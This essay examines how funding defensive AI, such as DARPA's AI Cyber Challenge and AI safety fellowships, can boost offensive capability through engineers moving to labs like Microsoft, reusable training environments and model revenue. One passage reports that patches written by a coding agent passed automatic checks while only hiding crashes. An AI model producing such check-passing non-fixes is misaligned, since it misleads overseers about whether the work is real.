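# How funding for defensive AI can advance offensive capability through people, tools and markets

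## What indirect spillovers are and why funders of defensive AI worry about them

Defensive AI is AI that its builders or funders intend mainly to prevent, detect or repair harm, such as a program that finds and fixes security flaws in software or a system that watches for signs of a new pandemic. Offensive capability is the ability to cause harm with AI, either through a purpose-made attack tool or through a general model (one trained for many tasks) that attackers can use like anyone else. An indirect spillover is a gain in offensive capability that comes from a defensive project's people, by-products or purchases, and it can occur even if nobody uses the project's product in an attack.

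Indirect spillover differs from ordinary dual use, in which someone uses the product itself to attack. For example, an attacker can run a flaw-finding program on other people's software and keep the results. Funders can limit dual use through measures such as restricting who gets the tool. These restrictions do little about indirect spillovers, because a project that restricts access to its product still trains engineers and pays suppliers.

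Indirect spillovers happen in three main ways. Engineers may take experience from a defensive project to a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general models. The software, test tasks and records that a project publishes may help others train general models or get more out of them. And a project that buys access to general models gives their makers revenue and, if it succeeds, publicizes what the models can do.

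### Relative speed and technology coupling

The usual case for funding protective technology early rests on differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that a commercially attractive technology is hard to ban because the ban has to hold nearly everywhere. People have more influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean advancing vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

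In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg illustrates why the order of inventions matters by imagining that people had invented vaccines before long sea voyages began. The New World might then have escaped its great epidemics. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggest that government and philanthropic research funders consider this principle when they set priorities.

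The worry about spillovers follows from the same principle. Bostrom called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral from a security perspective", with an exception for work by countries one regards as responsible. Suppose a grant brings a protective tool forward by a year and, through spillovers, brings the matching attack forward by a month. Defenders gain eleven months. If the attack also comes forward by a year, they gain nothing, however good the tool is. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that favours speeding up protective applications, argues that even a modest speed-up could put a protective capability ahead of the danger it addresses.

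Bostrom later used the term "technology coupling" for a stronger connection, in which developing one technology reliably tends to lead to another. The first may be a necessary precursor of the second, or the second may be an obvious next step. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the main example. Researchers who try to emulate a whole human brain in software may instead produce neuromorphic AI, which imitates some features of the brain without reproducing any particular brain. Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI was probably the worse result. A funder who paid for brain emulation because they preferred it to other kinds of AI could therefore get something more dangerous than if they had not funded it.

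Most indirect spillovers involve looser coupling than this. Software repair, for example, does not inevitably lead to a stronger general model. But weaker versions of both forms of coupling appear among the three routes. If a defensive tool works well only when built on a better general model, that model is a precursor, and funding the tool helps fund the model. If a project publishes tasks that developers can easily train models on, a stronger model is a possible next step. The strength of these links is an empirical question and can vary by project.

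### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) is a good case to study because much of it is public. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025, and ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, joined in March 2024. Teams had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and patches software flaws without human help. The targets were programs used in hospitals, utilities and financial systems, and they were open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse their code.

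A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, reports that each finalist received $2 million to spend the next year refining its system. The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. ARPA-H committed $20 million to prizes and to moving the technology into real use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The two agencies added $1.4 million, or $200,000 a team, for building the systems into working infrastructure software.

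Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had access to the organisers' database and all seven systems, and their paper, *SoK*, gives the most detailed account of the final. It ran for about 143 hours, during which no human could intervene. The systems worked through 53 challenge projects, of which 48 counted towards the score. Some challenges required them to search a whole program, and others to check one recent change. The organisers had planted flaws in most of the scored projects. These were largely handmade and inspired by historical bugs, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. A team earned one to two points for an input that made the program fail, which proved that the flaw was real, and three to six for a working patch, with more points for speed. The scoring thus favoured repair, but the systems also produced inputs that triggered the flaws, which an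 attacker would want.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results: together, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number to 63, so the same results can appear as 77% found and 61% patched (out of 70) or 86% and 68% (out of 63). DARPA's text also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but 43 out of 54 is 80%. At the semifinal, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, with 11 patches, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

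DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task but doesn't define a task. By Trail of Bits' figures, the seven teams together spent about $355,000 on computing and language models in the final, or a little over $1,000 per team for each of the 48 scored challenges. The $152 must therefore refer to a much smaller unit of work, of which there were more than 2,300. It is certainly not the cost of repairing a flaw, since dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 each. That figure leaves out development costs, and the teams often duplicated one another's work.

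The other figure is for model credits. DARPA says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $50,000 per finalist to support development for the final, or $150,000 a team. Zhang and colleagues report $50,000 per team, alongside $85,000 for cloud computing. Their figure appears to be the spending limit for the scored round, because they report that Team Atlanta, the winner, spent $29,400 on models, or 59% of its budget.

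DARPA committed to releasing all seven systems as open source, along with the challenges, the competition software and records of how the systems behaved. Four systems came out on the day of the results, and the others followed. The routes through people, tools and markets are all visible in the programme: members of the winning team went on to Microsoft, other developers have reused parts of the published systems, and all seven teams ran commercial models.

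### Training environments and harnesses

One of the two by-products that matter most for the tools-and-data route is the reinforcement learning environment, a task with an automatic check of success. For example, a developer gives a model a program with a known flaw and asks for a fix. A script then rebuilds the program, replays the input that used to crash it and runs the program's ordinary tests. If everything passes, the model receives a reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The developer repeats this many times over many flaws. An AIxCC challenge contains most of the necessary parts because the organisers had to score the competition without a human judge. By changing the reward, a developer can use the same flawed program to train a model to find the crashing input instead.

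Such material needs further work before it makes good training data. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, write patches for the planted flaws. Human reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 patches that passed the automatic checks, often because the patch hid the crash without fixing the underlying mistake. A model trained on those checks alone would be rewarded for bad repairs.

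The other by-product is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. (Security researchers also use the word for a small program that feeds inputs to the code being tested.) Buttercup, the system from Trail of Bits, divides patching among several agents. One looks for the root cause, another writes the patch, another gathers the relevant code, and another studies failed attempts and suggests corrections. The company built it around mid-priced models because it believed that a well-divided problem does not need the strongest ones. A harness lets an existing model do more without changing the model itself, and anyone who obtains the harness may be able to plug in a better model later.

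These by-products are close to what Forethought recommends building. Its paper lists specialised datasets, automatic performance tests and scaffolding (another word for much of what a harness does) among the best ways to speed up a protective application. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, a companion piece by two Forethought researchers (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), favours good datasets over scaffolding made for one model, since the next generation of models may make the scaffolding useless. That is sensible advice for defence, but it increases spillovers, because data that remains useful across generations of models is also useful to more of the people who train them.

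Cybersecurity is probably an extreme case of spillover through training environments, because a computer can often check a software repair in minutes, whereas a claim about a vaccine may need an experiment on living cells or animals. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect work that has to wait for biological experiments to be slower to automate. Findings from cybersecurity may therefore overstate how much spillover training environments would cause in biosecurity.

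### What the grant changes

A grant's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If an engineer leaves a defensive team for a frontier lab but would have joined the lab anyway, at the same time and with the same skills, the move is not a spillover from the grant.

The benefits of defensive AI should also be measured against what older tools can do. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks, on the 63 flaws planted for AIxCC. It found 34. The finalists' systems found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer missed, so the gain over the older method is closer to 22 flaws than to 54. This comparison somewhat understates the finalists' advantage, because the researchers pointed the fuzzer only at the parts of each program through which a planted flaw could be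 reached, while the competing systems had to find those parts themselves.

Bostrom argued that even if every feasible technology arrives eventually, funding can still change when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. *Differential technological development*, a compilation on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt take seriously a milder objection, that funding may make little difference. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, charitable money may displace investment that the market would have made, and automation may soon make today's work easy to repeat. They still think a short-lived speed-up is worth having if it comes at a crucial time.

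A grant's spillovers also depend on what would have happened without it. If a company would have assembled the same training tasks six months later, the grant's contribution to offence is six months of earlier access. But the benefit may shrink more than the harm. Suppose a company would have built an equivalent repair tool and kept its bug records private. A grant that requires the records to be published then adds little to defence but gives everyone access to them.

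### The argument that the net effect is small

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt briefly address the general worry, asking whether work on a useful application shortens timelines, meaning the time remaining until AI transforms society. They first consider applications that seem peripheral to core AI progress, such as tools for automated negotiation, and see only two effects on timelines. Such an application may speed up AI progress by adding to general excitement and so attracting investment, but it also slows progress by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI. They expect the net effect to be very small, and conclude that a well-chosen application's other consequences will almost certainly matter more.

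Other applications could affect timelines noticeably, for instance because automating research in one field helps to automate it in another. In these cases, they call for comparing the benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and AI as a whole arrived somewhat later. They add that the balance may shift over time, because the world loses more by going without good AI applications as such applications come to drive more of what matters.

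The first half of the argument is plausible for a negotiation tool, but the argument includes no numbers, and two opposing effects have a small net effect only if both are small or they are about equal. It is also doubtful that AIxCC belongs in the peripheral group. Finding and repairing flaws is programming, and AI research is partly programming, so better training material for the first may also help the second. Forethought's paper lists information security tools among its promising applications, but its appendix does not specify whether they count as peripheral.

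Timelines are also an imperfect measure of offensive capability. A set of bug-finding tasks could make the next general model noticeably better at breaking into computers without making transformative AI arrive any sooner. A funder who fully accepted the argument about timelines would still have to consider that risk.

The argument also considers only how defensive projects slow work on general models by occupying engineers. That effect lasts only as long as the project. The $2 million for each AIxCC finalist paid for about a year of development, after which the engineers were free to take what they had learned elsewhere.

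## Where engineers trained on defensive projects go next

A defensive project produces experienced people as well as software, and its funder has little say in where they work afterwards. The project selects capable people and gives them experience that would have been too expensive to get on their own. If it is a competition, it also ranks them publicly, which helps employers decide whom to hire. When the funding ends, a company with more computing power and data hires them, sometimes as a group.

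Some of what these engineers know is in their code, which an employer can use without hiring them if the project published it. To get their tacit knowledge, working relationships and research taste, a company has to hire them. Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to write down, such as a feel for when a model's bug report is wrong. Working relationships let a group start quickly in a new place, because the members already know who is good at what. Research taste is a sense of which problems are worth attempting and which approaches will fail. Computing budgets, private code and customer records stay with the organisation that owns them, but an engineer who leaves a small project for a large company usually gains access to far more of these than they give up.

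### What Team Atlanta gained from AIxCC

Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC, is the best-documented case. Its members were professors, students and former students of Georgia Tech, engineers from Samsung Research, and researchers from two South Korean universities. According to Georgia Tech's *All In for AI Cyber Challenge Finals in Las Vegas*, every member had some connection to Georgia Tech, and the team's leader, Taesoo Kim, was both a professor there and a vice president of Samsung Research. So AIxCC did not discover these people or introduce them to one another, and Kim already worked in industry.

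The competition changed how the team used AI. The team began sceptical of AI tools and completely changed its mind along the way, according to a podcast summary from OpenSSF, an industry group that works on the security of open-source software. That change came through expensive practice, which donated credits helped to pay for. In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, Kim says the team used more than 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) on one OpenAI model, and it used other models too.

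The lessons in Team Atlanta's account of the final come mainly from running a large system under pressure. For example, the system had a rule against patching the small programs that testers use to feed inputs to the code, and it identified them by the word "fuzz" in the file path. Hours before the deadline, the team noticed in a test run that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects, so the rule could have stopped the system from patching them. The scored projects turned out not to have the prefix. The team also learned from constant testing that GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, often did better than larger models on the team's tasks, and that existing program-analysis tools needed a lot of work before they could handle real software. Anyone can now read these lessons, but knowing that a small model sometimes beats a large one is less useful than being able to judge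 when it will.

Winning gave the team a choice of employers. Kim says the members discussed which company to join and saw the most opportunity at Microsoft, which has the Windows code and owns GitHub, one of the world's largest stores of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC results*, Microsoft had already supplied the competition with expertise and with cloud credits for the semifinal.

### From the competition to Microsoft's models

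Kim and several teammates joined Microsoft together, apparently in early 2026. That May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH, a harness in which more than 100 specialised agents look for flaws, debate whether each is real and, where they can, prove it by building an input that triggers the flaw. Microsoft credits its Autonomous Code Security team, several of whose members came from Team Atlanta, and says the system is built around the lessons of AIxCC. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* instead credits FORGE, a new Microsoft lab that Kim leads. The name stands for "Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation", although Georgia Tech gives the last word as "Exploration". Neither account separates the Team Atlanta members' contributions from those of their new colleagues.

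MDASH and Team Atlanta's competition system both divide the work among specialised agents, use more than one company's models or more than one size of model, keep conventional program analysis where it is cheaper, and look for a crash as proof of a flaw. These similarities are only weak evidence of transfer, because Trail of Bits also split its system into specialised agents, and by 2026 the approach was common. Kim's testimony is better evidence: "Every single activity that we've done at Microsoft was influenced by AIxCC." Kim is in a position to know, although the interview promotes the product.

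The group used insights from the competition, but Kim says in the interview that Microsoft's support let it go from choosing a project to a production-ready system in six months. Kim also says that large companies have data, computing power and engineers on a scale that universities cannot match, and that the group no longer worries much about funding.

In the summer of 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a small model for finding flaws in large bodies of code. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) explain in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that Microsoft derived it from MAI-Thinking-1, a line of general models that the company trained from scratch. They say the small model can handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, leaving the hardest to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and that this halves the cost. When asked how MDASH had informed the new model, Kim said that the group was working closely with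 Microsoft AI, the division that trains the company's models, on how to construct the reinforcement learning environment. The group had also supplied a dataset of past scans of internal projects. Within about a year of the AIxCC final, then, people whom the competition had trained were helping a developer of general models train one of its models.

### How much of the move counts as a spillover

By May, Microsoft's engineers had used MDASH, a defensive product, to find 16 flaws in the networking and authentication parts of Windows. Four were critical and could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Microsoft fixed all 16. At that point, only its engineers and a small group of customers could use MDASH. A funder who wanted safer software would probably see this as a success for the grant.

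It is also unclear whether any general model improved. The documented transfer went from a general model to a specialised one, when Microsoft AI built a security model from its MAI-Thinking-1 line. For a general model to gain, the division would have to reuse the environments, data or methods in its main training. It has a motive to do so, since its recruitment text describes a plan to build "the world's most powerful AI models", and skill in designing training environments is useful outside security. But neither Kim nor Suleyman and Gallot report a gain in a general model.

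Microsoft might well have built something similar without Team Atlanta. It already had two groups doing offensive research on Windows, known as MORSE and WARP, and both worked with the Autonomous Code Security team on the flaws that MDASH found. It had decades of records of attacks and repairs, and many customers for security products. A company in that position would probably not have gone long without an AI system for finding flaws. If so, the new recruits changed when MDASH arrived and how good it was at first, and their contribution is better measured in months than as the whole value of the system. (Whether they would have ended up at such a company without AIxCC is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

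The stronger reason for concern is the direction of the group's research since the move. In AIxCC, an input that crashed the program was enough to prove a flaw. Kim says the group is now working on automatic exploitation, which means testing whether an attacker could use the crash to take control of the program. Kim says this helps defenders because a working exploit shows how serious a flaw is, and they can replay it to check that a patch stops the attack. Another goal is to make MDASH work on programs whose source code is not available, such as many Windows device drivers. Defenders need this for old or third-party software. But attackers need both abilities too, and someone attacking commercial software seldom has its source code.

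The case for a spillover is therefore stronger for attack tools than for general models. Even with attack tools, the danger depends on whether the methods spread beyond Microsoft through publication, theft or further job changes. Kim expects defenders to have the advantage, because developers can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and believes attackers might now lose for the first time.

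Team Atlanta pledged $2 million, half of its final prize, to a Georgia Tech laboratory for further research, running the competition system on open-source projects, and supporting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The money keeps some of the expertise in public research, though it also pays to train more people whom companies may want to hire. Kim could also return to Georgia Tech, because Microsoft's profile lists Kim as on leave from a professorship there.

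Nobody appears to have published a comparable account of where members of the other six finalist teams went. Team Atlanta, the winner, may be unusual. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori were established companies with their own customers, so their engineers had jobs to go back to after the competition, whereas university teams lose members when students graduate. A funder who generalised from Team Atlanta alone would probably overestimate how often whole groups move to large AI developers.

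### The DARPA Grand Challenge and Mechanize

More engineers moved in the same way after an earlier series of DARPA competitions. In 2004, 2005 and 2007 the agency held races for driverless vehicles, partly because Congress wanted a third of the army's ground combat vehicles to run without crews by 2015. In 2009 Google started the self-driving car project that later became Waymo, under Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won the 2005 race. It hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team that won in 2007; Mike Montemerlo, who had led Stanford's software work; and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a driverless motorcycle.

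The steps match those of the Microsoft case, except that Google recruited from rival teams after the races had shown it who the best people in the field were. Here a military programme ended up advancing a civilian industry, which shows that skills can serve purposes quite different from the funder's. Google's hires also probably made more difference than Microsoft's. Few companies were working seriously on driverless cars in 2009, so a handful of hires could advance the whole industry. By 2026, when Microsoft made its hires, several companies were already using AI to find software flaws.

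Mechanize's founding involved less engineering and a shorter path to general models. Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that measures trends in AI, and much of its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about AI's risks. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and builds reinforcement learning environments for training AI agents. Epoch's funders had a protective purpose, although its work was not defensive AI in the sense of a tool that prevents harm. The founders took with them mostly research taste, including a detailed idea of what current models could not yet do.

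Microsoft's general models would benefit only if the company carried gains from its security model back to its main models. Mechanize's product, by contrast, is made for training general models. Mechanize's net effect is still uncertain, because other firms sell similar environments and the labs build their own. But the case shows that a funder cannot assume that the people on a project share its aims, or will still share them after they leave.

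### Where AI safety fellows work

Individual cases don't show how often people move from protective work to general models. The best counts come from AI safety fellowships, which support people for a few months while they do research, usually with a mentor. These programmes train researchers more than builders of security tools, so their rates may not apply to people in a competition like AIxCC. The counts do show that these moves are hard to measure, even for organisations that try.

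MATS, the largest of the fellowships, surveyed former fellows from its first four programmes for *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024), and has also analysed a newer survey from the third quarter of 2025. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS.

| Source | Sample | Coverage | In safety work | In capability work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
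| *MATS alumni impact analysis* | 72 former fellows | 46% response rate | 78% | 1.4% |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 former fellows | Response rate not given | No usable figure | No usable figure |
| Clay | 647 profiles | A third to half of former fellows (estimate) | About 80% | Not given |

The 1.4% in the first row represents one person. A correction to the analysis lists three former fellows who chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" to describe their jobs, but two of them answered too late to be included in the statistics. Including them would raise the share to about 4%. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main training of its general models. Another worked there on both pretraining and alignment (making models behave as intended), and the third worked with safety start-ups at an incubator. More than half of those eligible did not reply. If one in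 ten of these non-respondents worked on capabilities, the true share would be around 6%.

The 2025 survey is newer but less informative. MATS warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful former fellows. The survey's table also counts many of the same people under both AI safety organisations and frontier labs. Of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort, it places 94% at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. A lab can employ someone to work on either safety or capabilities, so the table can't be used to work out how many people are making general models more capable.

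Clay's figure of about 80% agrees with the one *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives for the programme's 446 fellows. But Clay produced it quickly, with AI tools and personal judgement, and calls it a rough indication. People who have left the field may also be less likely to list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn. A less reassuring figure comes from a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026), who calls MATS fellows "our alumni" and says eight hold safety jobs for every one in a capability job. That would put about 11% of the people in those two groups in capability work. The commenter does not explain how they sorted the jobs, and different definitions could account for much of the gap between 1.4% and 11%.

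Anthropic runs a fellowship in safety research and reports that over 40% of its first cohort then joined the company full-time. The figure shows that a training programme can supply staff directly to a frontier lab, but it does not distinguish safety research from other roles. In September 2026, MATS was advertising for an analyst to improve its outcome data. The advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), describes MATS's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

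The surveys are more useful on how training helps careers. When MATS asked former fellows in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. These benefits are close to the steps of the talent route, and suggest that public recognition matters nearly as much as skill. Such programmes also seem to influence what people work on. Bergal, who makes training grants at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that in a 2023 survey of people in or near work on global catastrophic risks, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. But the survey sampled people whose work the funder valued, so it could not show how many others had used their training elsewhere.

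Another comment under Bergal's essay argues that the programme can be worthwhile even if some fellows go into capability work, because safety is the smaller field. In its example, there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each side. The ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. That is an improvement only if the ratio is what matters. If danger depends mainly on how soon very capable models arrive, the 500 extra capability researchers still increase it by making those models arrive sooner.

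These figures also count every job equally, although careers vary enormously in their effects. One former fellow in the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The three people who left Epoch AI would barely change a survey's results, but they founded a company that makes training material for general models. A funder could therefore see that only a small share of people move into capability work and still miss the few moves that matter most.

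### The dispute over the founding of frontier labs

The largest such moves may have been the foundings of the frontier labs. DeepMind's founders approached Peter Thiel, one of their first major investors, after a conference that an AI safety organisation had started. OpenAI's founders gave safety as a reason for creating it in 2015, and several of the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021 had worked on safety there. A commenter on Bergal's essay argues that all three labs were, loosely speaking, products of efforts to bring people into work on existential risk, and that if their foundings count, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far.

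Others in the same discussion reply that anyone who counts the labs as a harm must count benefits just as broadly. They say the same efforts produced a movement that worried about catastrophic risks early and gave people somewhere to turn when AI became a public concern. One commenter doubts that the world would have gained much time without the acceleration, and thinks it would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them. The commenter who argues most fully for counting the benefits still finds it plausible that the overall effect has been strongly negative.

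It is fair to count both sides, but which is larger depends on how much later similar labs would have appeared and what people would have done with the extra time. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, discussed a smaller version of this problem in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to make models easier to steer. It also made models far more useful, which helped start the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT.

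Kidd is "50-50" on whether this work advanced capabilities unnecessarily, and thinks someone else would soon have done it. Kidd also doubts that the safety field would have achieved much if the boom had come a year or two later, since the field was small then and grew largely because of the boom. This argument is reasonable, but Kidd runs a programme that depends on safety training being worthwhile. The argument also leaves out what governments and the public might have done with the extra time.

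For a grant made today, the most relevant reply to the commenter is that so many people now work on AI for other reasons that a few more recruits will speed it up much less than the early ones did. That is probably true of general AI research, but it is less convincing for skills that are still scarce, such as getting language models to find and exploit flaws in large programs. Team Atlanta's members had spent two years and used many tokens learning to get models to find flaws, the first half of that skill, which may be why a company as large as Microsoft hired several of them at once.

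## Whether defensive jobs keep engineers away from frontier labs

If an engineer on a defensive project would otherwise have been training general models at a frontier lab, the project slows that lab slightly. This effect, called absorption, counteracts talent spillovers. But a project may also train people who would never otherwise have entered the field, which adds to the supply of engineers the labs can hire. A funder therefore needs to know where engineers would have worked without the project, as well as where they go after it.

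### Who loses staff when a defensive project hires

Defensive jobs can keep engineers away from frontier labs only if engineers are scarce. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, describes the extreme case, in which the number of researchers is fixed. If people are the only input, total spending on research equals the number of researchers times their average pay, so more spending can only raise pay. A single employer can still grow, but only by taking researchers from others.

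To see how close reality comes to this, Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US survey data to compare researchers' pay with changes in federal research spending between 1968 and 1994. According to Romer, that spending grew by 11% as a share of the economy during the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, and Goolsbee estimated that the increase raised pay by 6.2% for physicists and 5% for aeronautical engineers. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such rise, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). That makes it more likely that the military spending was the cause.

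Goolsbee concluded that standard estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because much of the money goes into higher pay. Companies without federal funding then have to pay their engineers more too, which leads them to do less research. Goolsbee treats this as a cost of public spending. A funder who wants frontier labs to move more slowly would count it as a benefit if the labs were among the companies that cut back. Universities, security companies and other defensive projects have less money to match a higher offer and are likelier to lose people, so the labs probably aren't the first to cut back.

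In practice, higher pay draws more engineers into the field, but only a limited number. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay increases the number of engineers in the field by s% and leads other employers to cut their staff by d%. Then a share d/(s + d) of the jobs in a new project is offset by staff reductions at other employers, and the rest add to the field. All of the jobs are offset if s is zero, and half are if s and d are equal.

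The supply of engineers responds more as time passes. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that decisions to study engineering in the US are "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. But a first degree takes about four years, and the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* notes much longer lags for doctorates. Pay can jump before the new graduates arrive, and Kuehn and Salzman describe how it may then rise and fall in cycles. Immigration can change the number of engineers faster, within about a year where visas allow, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018). Foreign students also responded more strongly than Americans when US universities expanded their doctoral programmes in science and engineering. By Romer's figures, annual doctorates rose from 4,500 to 9,000 among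 foreigners between 1986 and 1995, and from 8,000 to 10,000 among US citizens.

An experienced programmer can probably learn to build AI security tools faster than a student can earn a degree. Team Atlanta learned in about two years. Defensive jobs may therefore keep fewer engineers away from frontier labs within a few years, as more people learn the skills.

Military research is the main evidence against relying on absorption at all. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, as well as French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well or badly, which makes the effect of their money hard to isolate. The researchers therefore used changes in national military research budgets, which tend to follow wars, elections and terrorist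 attacks. When public funding for an industry's research rose by 10%, companies in that industry spent about 4.3% more of their own money on research. Moretti and colleagues later put the figure at 5% to 6%.

Companies also employed more researchers. In French industries, 10% more public funding led to about 3.9% more research staff. Researchers' pay did not clearly rise. This conflicts with Goolsbee's result less than it seems, because Goolsbee studied pay across whole professions in one country, whereas Moretti and colleagues studied individual industries, which can recruit from other industries and from abroad.

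If AI is like those industries, public money for defensive AI will draw people into AI generally, and some of the additional private research will happen at frontier labs. Moretti and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that scientists on publicly funded projects learn things with both military and civilian uses. They also note that Silicon Valley companies increasingly look for recruits at the Pentagon and the National Security Agency. Still, aircraft and chemicals may be a poor guide to AI, and the study did not follow individual researchers from job to job.

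### A formula for one engineer

The effect of one engineer's defensive job on the labs is roughly:

net absorption = (A × a) − (L × b)

A is the number of years the engineer spends in the defensive job instead of at a frontier lab. L is the number of later years at a lab that the project made possible or more productive. The weights a and b measure how much the engineer adds to the lab's output in each of those years, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A positive result means the project kept work away from the labs, and a negative one means it supplied them with more.

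Two examples with invented numbers show how the net effect can change between positive and negative. In both, a weight of 1 represents one year of work by an experienced lab engineer.

Suppose a senior engineer leaves a lab for a two-year defensive project and then goes back. They would otherwise have stayed at the lab the whole time, so the lab loses two years of their work. What they learned on the project makes them 10% more productive for the next four years, which gives the lab back 0.4 years of work.

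A new graduate joins the same project. They would otherwise have had a 10% chance of working at a lab, and their time there would have had a weight of 0.5 because of their inexperience, so the lab's expected loss over the two years is 0.1 of a year. After the project, their chance of spending the next four years at a lab is 40%, up from 10%. That adds 1.2 expected years, and at a weight of 0.8 the lab gains 0.96 of a year.

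| Invented example | Lab work absorbed (A × a) | Lab work added (L × b) | Net absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior engineer from a lab | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | +1.6 |
| New graduate | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | −0.86 |

The graduate's result is hard to reverse. The example assumes that the project raises their chance of a lab career by 30 percentage points, but a rise of just over three would be enough to cancel out the project's absorption. The senior engineer's result depends mostly on the assumption that they would otherwise have stayed in lab work. If they had already decided to leave it for good, the project absorbed nothing.

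AIxCC was closer to the graduate's case. None of the top three teams came from a frontier lab, so the competition probably took very few people away from the labs. Team Atlanta's leader already worked in industry, and some of the team might well have joined a large technology company anyway. But without the competition, they would have been much less likely to learn to build AI systems that find flaws, or to be helping Microsoft train a model by 2026. For them, L should include only the years of AI work that the competition made possible, and A is close to zero.

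### Pay, retention and departures

The labs' pay makes it difficult for defensive projects to recruit their engineers. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Fortune (2026) that colleagues were leaving partly for large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, and partly for shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Universities and charities cannot offer such shares. The published evidence mostly compares the labs with one another, so it does not show how much more they pay than defensive employers.

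Many lab employees leave within two years. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses hiring data, found that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says these employees joined between 2021 and early 2023. Most of that period was before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so the rates may have changed since.

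Engineers who leave one frontier lab often join another. According to Fortune (2025), engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to move to Anthropic than the reverse, and the corresponding ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. A defensive project that recruits an engineer who is about to leave OpenAI may therefore still keep them out of a frontier lab, because they might otherwise have joined Anthropic.

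Pay isn't the only thing that keeps people at a lab. OODA Loop reported that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to match Meta's offers and said that employees were staying anyway. In 2026 the Chinese news outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic CEO急了* that Amodei had warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money. The report is second-hand, but if it is right, defensive employers will find the labs' newer recruits harder to attract than the earlier ones.

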